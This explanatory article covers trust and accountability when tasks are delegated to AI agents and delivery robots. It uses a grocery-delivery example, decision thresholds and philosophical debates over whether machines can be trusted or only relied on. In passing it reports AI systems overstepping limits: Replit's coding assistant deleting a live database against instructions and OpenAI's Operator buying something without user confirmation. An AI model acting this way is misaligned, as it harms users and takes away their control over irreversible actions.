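# Trust and accountability when a task is delegated to an AI system

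## What happens when a task is handed to an AI system?

Delegation means giving another party a task, and the authority needed to carry it out, to achieve one's own goal. People have always delegated to other people, as when a parent sends a child out for bread or a company hires an accountant. They now also delegate to AI systems, which are machines and programs that can work out the steps to a result from an instruction in ordinary language or a scene captured by a camera.

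A task is a named action with a required result, stated conditions and limits on how it may be done. "Pay the March electricity bill from the joint account, and touch nothing else" is a task, but "Sort out my finances" is hardly specific enough to be one. The party that delegates the task is the trustor, and the party that is to perform it is the trustee. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into pieces, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and takes a risk in doing so.

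### Advising and acting

Many AI systems only advise. A chatbot answers a tax question or a route planner suggests a road, and nothing else changes until a person acts on the answer. An agent takes the action itself, either through software tools such as an email account or a payment service, or through a robot body. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the difference with drafting an email and sending one. The user can delete a bad draft but cannot take back a message that a client has already read. Tomašev and colleagues also class financial trades and database deletions as irreversible, and argue that irreversible tasks call for tighter controls.

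AI systems can cause harm through the advice they give or the actions they take. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of both. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice, which could hurt a business only if somebody followed it. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In these two cases, the system did the damage without a person having to act on its output.

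Handing a task to a robot raises further problems because a robot has a physical body. The international standard for robot vocabulary defines a robot as "an actuated mechanism programmable in two or more axes" that moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues start from that definition in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the report of a 2023 seminar, and point out that a robot can injure people, which a program on a screen cannot do directly. A robot also still takes up space after it is switched off, unlike an uninstalled app, so a delivery robot that stops on a narrow pavement can still block a wheelchair.

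By late 2026, anyone with a modest subscription can delegate tasks to a software agent. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September and opened them to a cheaper subscription in December. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, they can schedule meetings, arrange travel, debug computer systems and write code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can send email. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can sign in to websites through a password manager and that US subscribers can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Wheeled robots also deliver groceries and meals along the pavements of several British towns.

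Whether an AI system advises or acts often depends on a product's settings. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Until the user approves, the agent has only advised. A person who approves or watches the steps while the trustee does the task is supervising it. According to the *Workspace agents security overview*, OpenAI's workplace agents require human approval by default for actions that change something, but whoever builds an agent can configure this, so the same program may be close to an adviser in one office and act alone in another.

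### A delivery vehicle and 5 kg of groceries

*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) uses the example of a user who wants an autonomous vehicle to deliver 5 kg of groceries. Suppose the customer orders from a shop a mile away and wants the bag at the front door by six o'clock. The customer is the trustor and the vehicle is the trustee. The shop is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work on a task. The shop also delegates, since it hands its goods to the vehicle, but the customer is the one who wants the delivery. A manufacturer built the vehicle and wrote its software. Passers-by share the pavement with it without having agreed to. A public regulator decides whether and where such vehicles may run.

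Real deliveries involve much the same parties. In October 2026, the food-ordering company Just Eat extended a robot delivery trial to Cambourne, a Cambridgeshire town where the service reaches over 12,000 residents, according to Retail Times' *Just Eat expands autonomous delivery with Morrisons* (2026). The groceries come from the supermarket Morrisons, with around 12 items in a typical load. The robots come from Starship Technologies, which has had an agreement with the county council since 2022. It isn't immediately clear whether Just Eat or Morrisons is the deployer. Customers can't choose between a robot and a courier, because every order the Cambourne store takes through the app goes by robot. Deliveroo's robots also have a separate maker, the Californian firm Coco Robotics, according to Browning's *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics* (2026).

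Delegation begins with a goal that is wider than the task. The customer wants dinner, but the task is to bring this bag to this door by six, undamaged, without leaving the permitted paths. The vehicle can do this perfectly and the customer can still end up without the right dinner, for example because the shop packed the wrong pasta. The customer can also leave out information when turning the goal into an instruction. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a finding from aviation and medicine that a person with more experience tends to assume that the other party shares their knowledge, and so leaves details out of the request. The customer knows that the doorbell is broken, but unless somebody puts that into the order, the vehicle will wait outside and then leave without delivering the food.

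Next the trustee needs access, meaning what it can reach, and authority, meaning what it is allowed to do there. The two are easily confused. The vehicle has the address, a map, and a cargo box whose lock it can open. It may open the lock for the customer but may not leave the bag with a neighbour. Personal software agents can have very wide access; Parvez (2026) mentions emails, logins and calendar events in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*. Replit's assistant had the access to delete a database but not the authority, because its instructions forbade it. A limit that exists only in the instructions works only as long as the system follows them. If the assistant's account had not been able to delete the database, a misread instruction would have done far less damage.

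Whether a vehicle can do the job also depends on conditions that day, such as its battery charge, the weight already in its box, rain, or a closed footpath. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah stress that a vehicle with a good record may have a low battery that afternoon. A nearby vehicle with a full battery may also be unavailable because it is already committed to another order.

While performing the task, the vehicle leaves the shop, crosses roads, steers around people and waits at the door. Someone may supervise it, and Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring that is continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. For the grocery delivery, an operator could watch the camera feed for the whole trip, check it every five minutes, or get an alarm when the vehicle has stood still too long. Software agents can be supervised in similar ways. Ortiz writes that the new activity view for dots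 lets users monitor, stop or redirect work in the background.

It is much easier to check the results of some tasks than of others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, while judging a piece of open-ended research takes expensive labour. When an AI system delivers groceries, the customer can see whether the bag arrived, count the items and open the egg box, but can't see what happened on the way. The eggs could arrive intact even if the vehicle forced a cyclist into the road.

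The aftermath is everything that follows, which can include payment or a refund, repairs, a complaint, a claim from someone the vehicle hurt, or a change to its software. Accountability usually means that someone has to explain what happened, face judgment and bear the consequences. Most of that takes place at this stage, although contracts and laws have to settle much of it before the vehicle sets off.

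### Ability and reliability

Two properties of the vehicle matter before the shop sends it out. The first is ability, which means having the means to bring about the required result in the conditions at hand. For this delivery, the vehicle needs enough charge for the distance, room for 5 kg, working sensors and a passable route. Ability depends on the task and the moment. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah note that trust in a vehicle to carry 5 kg of groceries may not extend to picking up a passenger. A passenger needs a seat and much better protection in a crash.

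A reliable system performs its task consistently across repeated runs and changed conditions, and when it fails, people can foresee the failure and the harm is limited. One successful trip shows that a vehicle could make that trip, but it is little evidence of how the vehicle will perform on the next fifty. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control treat reliability, and found four recurring dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

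Consistency measures how predictably an AI system succeeds or fails when it repeats a task, such as delivering the same order along the same route every evening. The score for each task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. A delivery vehicle that arrives every time scores 1. One that arrives nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that arrives half the time scores 0, because nobody can predict whether it will arrive on a given evening. A vehicle that never arrives also scores 1. This is sensible, since the customer can plan around the failure, but a consistency score is of little use to anyone who does not also know whether the vehicle can do the job.

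Robustness is how well a system copes when conditions change. If a footpath is closed, a robust delivery vehicle takes another road and arrives late, while a brittle one gives up or behaves strangely. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, concerns how bad the failures are. For example, a collision is worse than a cold pizza.

Predictability includes whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail, so a less accurate system can be the better choice if it detects more of its own errors. A working group in Fisher and colleagues compares two systems that tell a vehicle where it is. System A is right 99% of the time but gives no warning when it is wrong, so the vehicle unknowingly steers by a false position 1% of the time. System B is right only 95% of the time but detects 95% of its errors, which leaves 0.25% undetected (5% of 5%). However, the vehicle with system B has to stop or call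 for help the 4.75% of the time that it detects an error. The example leaves out false alarms, which would add to the stops. A vehicle carrying groceries loses a few minutes if it stops on a quiet pavement, but stopping halfway across a busy road is worse.

A more capable AI system can be less reliable than a simpler one. For example, a vehicle that runs only on one flat mile of pavement, in daylight, and rejects every other job could be very reliable within its operating conditions, meaning the range of settings, inputs and tools for which someone has shown its ability. A far more capable vehicle that goes anywhere might fail now and then for reasons nobody can find. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 AI models on two sets of tasks and found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy had risen while reliability had improved only slightly. Newer models have come out since, so the size of that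 gap may have changed.

### Three questions about one delivery

Handing a task to the vehicle raises three questions: should the customer hand it over, what shows that the vehicle can do it, and who is accountable if it goes wrong? Each question calls for different facts, and one can have a good answer while another has a bad one, though in conversation people tend to merge them into a single worry about whether the vehicle is "safe" or "trustworthy".

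Whether to hand over the delivery depends partly on what the customer stands to lose. Suppose the vehicle completes 98 trips in 100. That is reliable enough for tonight's pasta. If the bag also holds medicine that the customer must take at seven, the customer may do better to fetch it in person, even though the vehicle and its record are the same. Someone with a full fridge, by contrast, can reasonably let a barely tested vehicle bring crisps. But the customer cannot accept a risk on behalf of the people on the pavement, which is one reason for having a regulator.

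Evidence about the vehicle, such as its test record, current charge and load, shows whether it can make the delivery. That evidence doesn't depend on how badly the customer wants dinner or what the shop promises. If the shop offers to refund double the price of a late order, the customer has less to lose and may sensibly order, but the offer doesn't add any charge to the battery.

Accountability concerns people and institutions. Suppose the delivery vehicle breaks a pedestrian's ankle. The shop sent it out at the busiest hour, the manufacturer's software miscalculated a distance, and the regulator had allowed vehicles of that width on that pavement. Even a good test record does not settle which of them owes the pedestrian an explanation or money. A solvent shop with good insurance may also still be running a vehicle that cannot reliably detect pedestrians. The pedestrian had no say in whether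 to hand over the delivery and never saw the evidence about the vehicle, yet has the most reason to ask who is accountable for it.

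## Why does trusting a machine mean trusting it with a particular action?

A customer who orders groceries from a delivery vehicle trusts it to bring one bag to one door by six. That doesn't mean the customer also trusts it to take a child to school. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council, built a theory around the idea that trust is specific to an action. They presented it in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998) for multi-agent systems, in which several programs pass tasks to one another, and defended it against economists in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000).

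In this theory, a trustor always trusts a trustee with a particular action and the goal it serves. Someone without a goal has nothing at stake and so has no need to trust anyone. If the action changes, the trustor has to evaluate the trustee again.

### From evaluation to delegation

The theory divides trusting into three steps. The trustor evaluates the trustee for the task, decides whether to depend on it, and then hands the task over. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the second step "reliance", although others reserve that word for depending on something that has no obligations, such as a shelf. The evaluation is a matter of degree, but the decision is yes or no. A customer can think highly of the vehicle and still decide to walk to the shop because it's a pleasant evening.

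The evaluation consists of several beliefs. For the grocery delivery, the main ones are:

- Competence: the vehicle can carry 5 kg for a mile and find the right door.
- Disposition: the vehicle will actually do it. In a person this is willingness, which includes both intending to do the task and sticking to that intention.
- Dependence: the customer needs the vehicle, or is at least better off using it.
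- Outside conditions: the footpath is open and nothing will get in the way.

Together these beliefs support another, that the groceries will arrive. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a human trustee must also believe in their own ability, since it is hard to trust someone who does not trust themselves.

They allow that a trustee may have no mind, but their 2000 paper works out the details only for trustees with beliefs and goals. People disagree about whether a machine can be willing. Still, a machine can fail in a way that resembles unwillingness, by not doing something it is able to do. Replit's coding assistant, for example, was able to leave the database alone but did not.

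Castelfranchi and Falcone turn the beliefs into a degree of trust by multiplying the trustor's confidence in each:

$$\text{degree of trust} = \text{opportunity} \times \text{ability} \times \text{will do it}$$

Opportunity covers the outside conditions. Suppose the customer is 95% sure the footpath is open, 98% sure the vehicle can make the trip, and 90% sure it will carry it through. The product is about 0.84. Because the terms multiply, excellent sensors cannot make up for a closed footpath.

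The formula assumes that the terms are independent, but they often aren't. Heavy rain can flood the path and blind the cameras on the same evening. The product then understates the vehicle's chances, because it counts the same wet evenings twice.

### Does "trust" add anything to a probability?

If trust is expressed as a number between 0 and 1, it looks a lot like a probability. The economist Oliver Williamson thought that trust in business was nothing more than that. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he argued that once somebody has calculated a risk and accepted it, calling the decision "trust" explains nothing more.

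*Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) retells one of Williamson's examples, in which a shipowner needed a loan to pay for repairs in Amsterdam. The London merchant bank Hambros lent him £200,000 after a telephone call, without a contract or any paperwork. The sociologist James Coleman had described this as trust, but also as a bet, which a rational person makes when the odds of winning are higher than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Williamson replied that the bet fully explains the loan. The bank knew the shipowner well and hoped for more of his business, so talk of trust was "redundant at best and can be misleading". It can mislead because it suggests that something other than calculation was at work. Williamson reserved the word for family, friends and lovers.

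Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that if trust were only a subjective probability, a person's own estimate of how likely something is, Williamson would be right to drop the word "trust". But they argue that the estimate must be based on something. They imagine a father whose daughter is going out accompanied by a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her. He has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A probability alone can't explain why some facts about the boy matter and others don't.

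How the trustor should respond to the estimate also depends on its separate values for ability and willingness. Suppose the shop employs two human couriers, and each has a 76% chance of delivering on time. One knows every street but often drops a job when a better one comes up (95% able, 80% willing). The other is keen but gets lost (80% able, 95% willing). A bonus for punctuality may fix the first courier's problem, but it won't help the second find the house, whereas a map would.

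The same is true of machines. If a delivery vehicle fails because it can't detect kerbs in the dark, it needs better sensors or a daytime route. If it detects the kerb but its software abandons the trip when a more profitable order arrives, the shop should change the software's priorities rather than buy new cameras. If the trouble is a blocked pavement, the council may be able to do more about it than the manufacturer.

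Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that people may decide differently at the same overall probability, depending on whether they doubt the trustee or the circumstances. This is a weaker point against Williamson, because even if people do decide this way, that is no reason to think they decide well. When the difference is reasonable, it is usually because the failures have different consequences. The lost courier eventually brings the food back, while the unwilling one may have eaten it, and a careful calculation can include that difference.

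Williamson could accept most of the reply. A bank that calculates carefully also asks whether a borrower is short of money or dishonest, and takes different precautions in each case. So Castelfranchi and Falcone show that a trustor needs separate beliefs about ability, disposition and circumstances, but not that these beliefs must be called "trust". The customer deciding about groceries still needs all three.

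Other critics have defended the concept of trust by redefining it. Cohen agrees with Williamson that trust is redundant if it means calculated risk, and defines it instead as relying on someone's commitment. Two firms might each do a deal without a contract, one because its partner stands to profit and the other because its partner gave its word. An observer would see no difference, but under this definition only the second firm trusts its partner. James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, argues that someone can calculate and still be open to betrayal. Both replies apply more easily to a shipowner than to a delivery vehicle, since it is far from clear that a vehicle can give its word or betray anyone.

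### Delegation without supervision

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo treats trust as a property of a relation between two parties. For example, if buyer $A$ buys goods $g$ from seller $B$, the purchase is $P(A, B, g)$ and trust is a property of it, written $T(P(A, B, g))$. The purchase can also happen without trust, but then the buyer has to spend time looking into the seller first. Taddeo finds accounts that look only at the trustor's beliefs incomplete because they leave out how trust changes the relation.

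Her general definition applies to people and machines alike. A trustor has a goal, and a trustee can perform an action that achieves it. If the trustor chooses to reach the goal through that action and considers the trustee trustworthy, the relation gains the property of being advantageous to the trustor, and this property is trust. Taddeo gives a shorter test in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*: "Delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust". In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is closed for the day, and Bob neither walks there to check nor asks Alice how she knows.

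Trust therefore saves the trustor the work of doing the task and of watching someone else do it. The grocery customer avoids a two-mile round trip and an evening in front of a camera feed. Supervision quickly reduces these savings. For example, a customer who walks beside the vehicle all the way home avoids only the effort of carrying the bag.

Taddeo proposes a formula for artificial agents, $y = (1-2x)^3$, where $x$ is the share of its resources that the trustor spends and $y$ is the level of trust. Spending nothing gives 1, or full trust, spending half gives 0, and spending everything gives −1, or complete distrust. The curve is a modelling choice and is not based on measurements. It also does not distinguish between two reasons for leaving a trustee alone. Someone might leave a vehicle unwatched because it is dependable, or because it is only carrying crisps and little would be lost if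 it failed.

People can also be tempted by the savings to stop paying attention, which Taddeo calls "trust and forget". Her example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, the software had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. People had delegated the estimate without supervising it, so they trusted the software in Taddeo's sense, but their trust was misplaced.

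### How likely does success have to be?

For artificial agents, Taddeo measures trustworthiness as the share of an agent's past attempts at a similar goal that succeeded. A rational agent trusts only agents whose share is above a threshold, which it sets by comparing the risks and benefits of delegating with those of doing the job itself.

Suppose a successful delivery is worth 10 to the customer and a failed one is worth −30, because it ruins a dinner for guests. Fetching the groceries in person is worth 4, after subtracting the trouble of the walk. If the vehicle succeeds with probability $p$, delegating is worth $10p - 30(1-p)$ on average. This is more than 4 when $40p > 34$, so delegating is better only if the vehicle has a better than 85% chance of success. The customer whose degree of trust came out at 0.84 should therefore fetch the groceries in person.

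More generally, let $b$ be the value of success, $c$ the cost of failure and $w$ the value of doing the job oneself. Delegation pays when

$$p > \frac{c + w}{b + c}$$

Adding the seven o'clock medicine to the bag raises the loss from failure to 300 and the threshold to 304/310, or about 98%. The table shows the threshold for some other cases.

| Order | Success | Cost of failure | Doing it oneself | Threshold |
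|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps, with a full fridge at home | 10 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Dinner, customer has a broken leg | 10 | 30 | 0 | 75% |
| Dinner | 10 | 30 | 4 | 85% |
| Dinner, customer is passing the shop anyway | 10 | 30 | 9 | 97.5% |
| Dinner and medicine | 10 | 300 | 4 | 98.1% |

A dinner delivery by the vehicle that completes 98 of every 100 trips is worth 9.2 on average, compared with 4 for walking. When the medicine is in the bag, the delivery is worth only 3.8 on average, so the customer should walk.

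The row with the broken leg follows Coleman's betting rule, which assumes that turning down the bet is worth nothing. Someone who is passing the shop anyway can have good reason to refuse a reliable machine simply because the alternative is easy. If someone enjoys the walk so much that doing it themselves is worth more than having it done, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, which no machine can meet.

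The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, though a late bag is better than a lost one, and it counts the customer's losses but not a pedestrian's. It also averages over outcomes, which may be wrong when one of them is intolerable. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore add an "acceptable damage" threshold. If the possible harm is above it, the trustor refuses, however unlikely the harm and however large the benefit. Many people feel this way about catastrophic risks, but the rule is hard to apply consistently. A customer who refused every small risk of death could not go out to fetch the medicine either, because a traffic accident could kill them.

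### Why trust does not carry over

A new task can change the chance of success, the threshold for trust, or both. Delivering medicine instead of crisps changes the threshold but leaves the chance of success about the same. Carrying a passenger instead of groceries changes both. In either case, the customer has to decide again whether to trust the vehicle.

Taddeo makes the same point about software, writing that trustworthiness "is not a general value". A program may be very good at collecting data on a user's recent purchases but bad at keeping those data private, and the more it collects, the more it could leak.

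Evidence carries over from one task to another more easily than trust does. A thousand grocery trips are good evidence of whether the vehicle could deliver library books of the same weight along the same pavement, because the two tasks use nearly the same abilities. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do in a different town, and no evidence of how much harm a failure would cause there.

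### Which tasks would people hand over?

Several surveys have asked people which tasks they would give to an AI system. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) is an early one, published before AI agents could carry out many everyday tasks from start to finish. Lubars and Tan collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and daily life, and asked American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk about them. Each participant saw one task and chose among four arrangements, from 1 (the person does it alone) to 4 (the AI does it alone). Half answered about doing the task themselves and half about asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. Lubars and Tan kept 992 of the 1,000 responses, about five per task in each version.

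None of the 100 tasks had an average answer that favoured full automation. The most common choice was 2, where the person leads and the AI assists. The averages varied widely. Scheduling an important business meeting scored 3.0, reading a bedtime story to one's child scored 1.8, and deciding a verdict on a jury scored 1.4. Among tasks for experts, diagnosing flu scored 2.4, while explaining a cancer diagnosis and treatment options to a patient scored 1.4.

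Participants gave the AI fairly similar ratings for its ability to schedule a meeting and to read a story (3.6 and 3.2 out of 5). But they wanted to read the story themselves much more than they wanted to schedule the meeting themselves (4.8 versus 2.6). In the threshold calculation, reading to one's child has a very high $w$.

Trust in the machine's ability had the strongest link with willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 for personal tasks and 0.59 for expert ones. The harm that a failure would do had no statistically significant link once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. The threshold calculation gives that harm a lot of weight, so it may be better to read the calculation as advice than as a description of how people think. The data are noisy, with only five answers per task and very little agreement among people answering about the same personal task. Because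 each person judged only one task, the survey can't show whether the same person would trust an AI with one thing and not another.

Later surveys asked each person about several tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. In 45.2% of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership between person and AI. Among those who voiced worries about using AI at work, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy, capability or reliability, about twice as many as feared losing their job.

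*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covers more than paid work. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults with experience of AI each judged nine tasks, one from each area of life in the survey. On a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of the task) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. In 15% of the judgments, people wanted the AI to do the entire task. Others wanted it to do most of the work but leave them the last step. One participant wanted the AI to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it.

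Trust in the agent for the task at hand again strongly predicted willingness to delegate, which was about half a point higher for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. A person's general attitude to AI made no detectable difference once Wheeler and colleagues had adjusted for the other factors. This fits the view that trust concerns particular actions, but the adjustment weakens the evidence. Trust in the agent was one of those factors, so if people who like AI in general also trust it more with each task, adjusting for that trust would hide the effect of their general attitude. It is also unsurprising that people who trust an agent to complete a task are more willing to let it do so.

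### Trusting a firm or a system in general

Cohen allows that someone can trust a partner to do one thing and insist on a contract for another. But people also say "I trust my bank" without naming an action, and if they mean it literally, trust can attach to a party as a whole. As Cohen explains, Williamson sees genuine trust this way. He thinks that a person who really trusts puts the whole relationship on "all-or-none terms" and doesn't monitor the other party. That may describe a good marriage, but it would be strange to trust a grocery robot that way.

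Taddeo argues that trusting a party without specifying an action would mean trusting it with everything. Someone who trusts a seller on eBay would then also have to trust that seller to be a good lawyer or astronaut. A buyer who thinks only that the seller is honest in general trusts the seller with every sale between them, which is still a limited class of actions. Similarly, someone who says "I trust my bank" probably means that they trust it to hold money, pay bills and keep accurate records, and few people would also let it choose their children's school.

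Trust in a machine is mostly trust in it to perform a particular action, but general trust in the company behind it also matters. Someone who subscribes to a personal agent picks the company before knowing most of the tasks that will come up. The firm's name is evidence about all of them, because the same people test its products and handle complaints. Taddeo compares trustworthiness to a founding date under a brand name, such as 1878, which customers take as a sign that the firm has done good work since then. That reputation is a reasonable starting point for a task that nobody has tried yet, but it is an average over the firm's past work, and may be based on delivering groceries when the new task is delivering medicine.

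## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

A customer who thinks a delivery vehicle can do the job, and lets it make the trip unwatched, trusts it in Taddeo's sense of delegating without supervision. Many philosophers would say the customer only relies on it. They reserve "trust" for something more than depending on a good performer, though after forty years of argument they still disagree about what else trust requires. The choice of word affects what the customer should check before ordering and who, if anyone, has wronged the customer if the delivery fails.

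### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

The modern distinction between trust and reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier imagines a shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have to keep shopping there, and they may count on new security guards to scare off poisoners. They then rely on other shoppers' fear but no longer trust those shoppers. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill, which may be minimal, rather than on their habits or fears.

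Annette Baier's best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant slept in one day, the neighbours might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust someone, however, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

Later philosophers built theories around this contrast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Richard Holton holds that trusting people means treating them as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Katherine Hawley puts less emphasis on feelings and motives. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will. A man might rely on his partner to cook every night without trusting her to, if he knows that she has never committed to it.

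These theories can conflict even over a human courier. If the courier delivers purely for the money and doesn't care what happens to the customer, Baier would say the customer only relies on the courier. Hawley would call this trust, because the courier took the job and will do it.

Betrayal is too strong a test of trust for most deliveries. Baier wrote that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers tended to forget the second part. A climber whose partner drops the rope does not feel betrayed while falling. A journal editor is annoyed when an author misses a deadline, but may feel betrayed if the author sends the promised paper to a rival journal, because their arrangement called for loyalty. Nobody expects much loyalty from a courier, so a customer whose courier forgets the bag will feel let down at most. A customer who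 doesn't feel betrayed by a delivery vehicle may therefore still have trusted it.

The same paper defines trusting someone as making oneself reliant on them within a joint enterprise. A better question about the vehicle is therefore whether it takes part in an enterprise with the customer or is just a tool the shop uses in one.

### The case against trusting AI

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks AI is only ever a tool. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argues that nobody can trust AI because it is a set of techniques for developing software, and its only peers are other such techniques, which don't trust anything.

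Bryson adds that nobody should need to trust an AI system. Engineers can build a system so that people know how likely it is to perform its assigned task, and only that task, and the people behind it must answer for any damage. She does not accept complexity as an excuse, because societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the people inside them also learn and act autonomously, and their brains are much harder to inspect than software. Records of who did what, and why, make this possible. In 2018 she held up driverless cars as a model, writing that after every death the world had known within a week what the car perceived, how it interpreted this and why it acted as it did.

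She therefore wants software firms to log who wrote which code and why, test it before release and monitor it in use. She would hold them liable unless they could prove they had taken this care. She also opposes making AI systems legal persons. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose liberty or property. No AI system suffers in the same way, so a firm could hide behind its software as "the ultimate shell company" if that software were a legal person.

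Bryson's argument implies that the grocery delivery customer should look for a known success rate, proper logs and a firm that is accountable for the vehicle. If the delivery fails, the customer has a complaint against the shop or the manufacturer, not the vehicle.

Bryson's point about peers is weaker than her point about knowledge. Patients trust surgeons, and small children trust their parents, without being their peers. Bryson may mean only that both parties must be able to make and believe promises, but that doesn't require them to be equals. Her point about knowledge is also open to objection, because a customer who knows that the vehicle completes 98 trips in 100 doesn't know whether it will complete tonight's, and has to decide whether to depend on it. Bryson also concedes that not all AI meets the standards of driverless cars. If the shop publishes no record, the customer cannot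 know how likely the vehicle is to complete a trip and has to go by the shop's reputation.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion from theories of trust between people. He was responding to an expert group whose 2019 guidelines for the European Commission called for "trustworthy AI" and included the technology itself among the things that should deserve trust. Ryan sorts the theories into three kinds:

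- Rational theories treat trust as a prediction. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do the task, thinks the trustee competent, and is vulnerable if the trustee fails.
- Affective theories add that the trustee must act out of goodwill, moved by the thought that someone is counting on them.
- Normative theories add instead that the trustee must have a commitment to the trustor and be a suitable person to blame for breaking it.

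AI meets the conditions of the rational theories, but Ryan argues that those theories describe reliance rather than trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will behave, so under a rational theory they could trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong. By his standard, a customer who compares the vehicle's success rate with a threshold is relying on the vehicle rather than trusting it, however careful the comparison.

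AI does not meet the other theories' conditions for trust because it doesn't care about anyone and cannot bear responsibility. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines that his wife needs to get to hospital but his car's robot chauffeur won't drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice. Ryan worries that calling such a machine trustworthy encourages people to imagine it has feelings and helps firms shift the blame onto it. He has no objection to people trusting the firm. If the delivery vehicle stops two streets away with the groceries, the customer can be disappointed in it but can feel betrayed only by the people who promised the delivery.

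Goodwill is the most disputed part of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that people trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and Margaret Urban Walker accepts that a trustworthy person may be motivated by pride in their role or even fear of penalties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes one goodwill theory that allows people to trust "agents, natural or artificial".

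Dropping the requirement of goodwill does little to make the vehicle trustworthy, because it has no commitments either. The shop made the promise about six o'clock. A software agent is a slightly harder case because it can write "I'll book the table tonight", which looks like a commitment. But if there is no table, the agent has nothing of its own to make amends with. Ryan confines his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and today's agents are far more general. They are also far more able, but his argument doesn't depend on AI lacking ability.

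If Ryan is right, developers should tell people how reliable a system is rather than try to make it seem trustworthy. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, defend this approach for machine-learning systems whose outputs someone can compare with the right answers. In one study they cite, users of software that helps child-welfare staff screen reports of mistreatment thought it unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran it on the same case. They also cite experiments in which people judged better how far to rely on a system once they could see a score for its reliability. The grocery app could similarly show how often the vehicle arrives on time on dry evenings and on wet ones.

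### Trusting a car and distrusting a vacuum cleaner

People who have never read philosophy say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics, objects that the betrayal test makes all these people wrong about their own attitudes. It seems to make perfect sense to distrust a neighbour's old car that hasn't passed a safety test in years. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

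How people talk about machines does not settle whether machines can be trusted, because people also say that their laptop loves to crash while they are teaching. Viehoff (2023) gives this example in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* and suggests asking which concept of trust would be most useful. He thinks a good concept should separate trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational, account for feelings such as betrayal, and make sense of distrust. He argues that if everyone shared one concept and knew what they meant by it, it would not matter whether that concept covered machines.

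In practice people don't all share one concept of trust, and Viehoff argues that the narrow concept then has an overlooked drawback, which is that it limits people's ability to distrust machines. Distrust is more than declining to rely on something. A customer who walks to the shop because it's a pleasant evening doesn't distrust the delivery vehicle, but one who walks because it nearly hit a cyclist last week does. Ryan could say that the second customer thinks the vehicle is unreliable. That is close, but in everyday speech "unreliable" suggests late groceries, and a vehicle that endangers cyclists may still deliver on time.

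### What trust in a machine could consist of

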